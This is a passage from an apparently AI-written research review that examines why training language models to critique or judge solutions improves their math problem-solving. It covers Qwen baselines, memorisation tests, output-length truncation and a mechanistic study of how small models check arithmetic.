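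Whatever the cause, a large gain on a Qwen base model is weak evidence of what the model learned from its training data. Gains from critique training vary with the starting model in much the same way. Critique fine-tuning greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, but barely changed the four post-trained models that Kapusuzoglu and colleagues tried. Verdict training added at most a few points to the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, and *Reasoning or Memorization* likewise found only marginal gains from RLVR on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

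Part of the gain may not reflect better problem-solving. As with the original CFT result, an outside evaluation found a higher baseline score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which reduces the gain from training on critiques of one problem from 14.9 points to 10.0.

Memorisation of test problems is a less likely explanation for some of the critique gains. When given 60% of each Minerva problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly only 0.4% of the time. Yet training on critiques for one problem raised its Minerva score from 17.3% to 40.4%, one of the largest gains in the experiment. The model could still have drawn on general skills from pretraining.

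Some results also show that the training signal matters. Training on correct solutions to the sail problem lowered scores, so training on any text about the problem was not enough. In the experiment on vision-language models, 2.4 points of the solving gain remained after controlling for output format. In *VeriThinker*, true and swapped labels shortened outputs, but random labels did not. A reinforcement learning run with random verdict labels would be the most useful control for the results of Chen and colleagues, because any gain it produced could not come from learning to judge.

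### Catching errors while reasoning

Chen and colleagues prefer the explanation that training a model to judge also helps it detect mistakes in its own reasoning as it writes. If this is right, the model should recover more often from a flawed start and check its work when something has gone wrong. Models that improve most at judging should also tend to improve most at solving.

The test with flawed openings supports this. The similar test in *VeriThinker* gives much weaker support, because verdict training there mainly removed needless checks. That would save tokens but would not help a model solve problems it previously got wrong.

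In other results, models improved at solving problems without improving at judging answers. The model trained with critique fine-tuning gained nothing from checking its own answers, and Critique-Coder could not use its critiques to choose among its own programs. Both tests involved finished answers, so the models might still have become better at correcting themselves partway through a solution. But Chen and colleagues cite earlier analyses in which most of the apparent checks that models wrote after reinforcement learning had little effect on the final answer.

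Errors that a researcher inserts may also be easier to notice than a model's own, because they can clash with the surrounding text. A better test would cut off the model's own failed attempts just after the first wrong step and have the model continue from there. If verdict training teaches models to catch errors, the trained model should recover more often here too, and should do so by correcting the wrong step instead of starting over.

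### Shorter outputs avoid new failures

Verdict training may look good next to solving training partly because solving training made the outputs of Qwen2.5 models longer. An attempt that reaches the token limit before giving an answer scores zero. If these cutoffs explain the results, verdict training should beat solving training where outputs are long, but should not beat the untrained model.

The MATH-500 results of Chen and colleagues are compatible with this. Suppose the solving-trained models wrote as briefly as the verdict-trained ones, except for some attempts that ran to the 10,240-token limit. The difference in average length would then imply that about 1% of the 1.5B model's attempts reached the limit, 9% of the 3B model's and 17% of the 7B model's. Verdict training led on this test by 0.9, 6.0 and 3.8 points, so failures at the limit could account for the whole lead at each size.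 The true shares are probably lower, because solutions that stayed under the limit also became longer.

However, verdict training's lead shrank across all six benchmarks as the difference in length grew, perhaps because longer reasoning helped on the competition problems. Rerunning both versions with a higher limit would separate the two effects.

This explanation applies to the comparison between two trained models. It cannot explain improvements over untrained models that already write short solutions, such as the Qwen2.5 models in *VeriThinker*. It may explain more in models that reason at length, because their untrained versions can also run out of space.

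### Computing an answer without using it to check

If judging often involves solving the problem again, better solving should make a model a better judge. Yet two of the three models that Chen and colleagues trained to solve problems did not improve at verification. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) suggests a possible reason. In small language models, the parts that check a sum seem to work separately from the parts that calculate it.

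The researchers studied four instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-Mini. Each model read a short word problem and a solution, then judged the solution by predicting the next word, such as "valid" or "invalid". The solution contained an addition, such as 5 + 8 = 13, followed by a final answer, such as "Jane has 13 apples". The researchers put a wrong number in the addition, the final answer, or both.

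When only one of the two numbers was wrong, average accuracy ranged from about 60% for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 99% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. A model scored a point only if it rejected the version with an error and accepted the correct version, so random guessing would score about 25%. All four models struggled when the same wrong number appeared in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples," even though they could all complete the sums with 100% accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 12.4% because it usually called these solutions valid.

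To find the cause, Bertolazzi and colleagues copied internal activity from one prompt to another and observed which parts changed the verdict. The verdict depended heavily on what they call consistency heads, which respond to whether the two numbers match. These are attention heads, the components that let a model relate one part of a text to another. They are in the lower and middle layers, but the correct sum becomes readable only in higher layers, after most of the checking is done. The models therefore compared 16 with 16 and detected no mismatch, although they could compute the correct sum, 13.

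The researchers then took the activity from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the sum was available, and added it to layer 1 at the next digit. Accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 points, with no marked loss on the errors the model could already detect. The model had the information it needed for a correct verdict but did not normally use it when checking.

Training a model to solve could therefore improve its calculations without improving its verdicts. This fits Sareen and colleagues' finding that models trained only on solving gave one-word verdicts no better than chance. Verdict training rewards a model for making its calculations available to the check, for example by writing out its own answer first. Every layer can then use that answer when the model produces its verdict.

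Bertolazzi and colleagues tested only additions of two single-digit numbers, and the models gave their verdicts without writing any reasoning. A larger model, or one that writes a critique first, may not have the same weakness. Their method for finding the relevant connections is also approximate and can miss some. The study examined finished models rather than training any, so it cannot show how the gap changes as a model learns to solve. Taking the same measurements on one model before and after solving training would test this directly.
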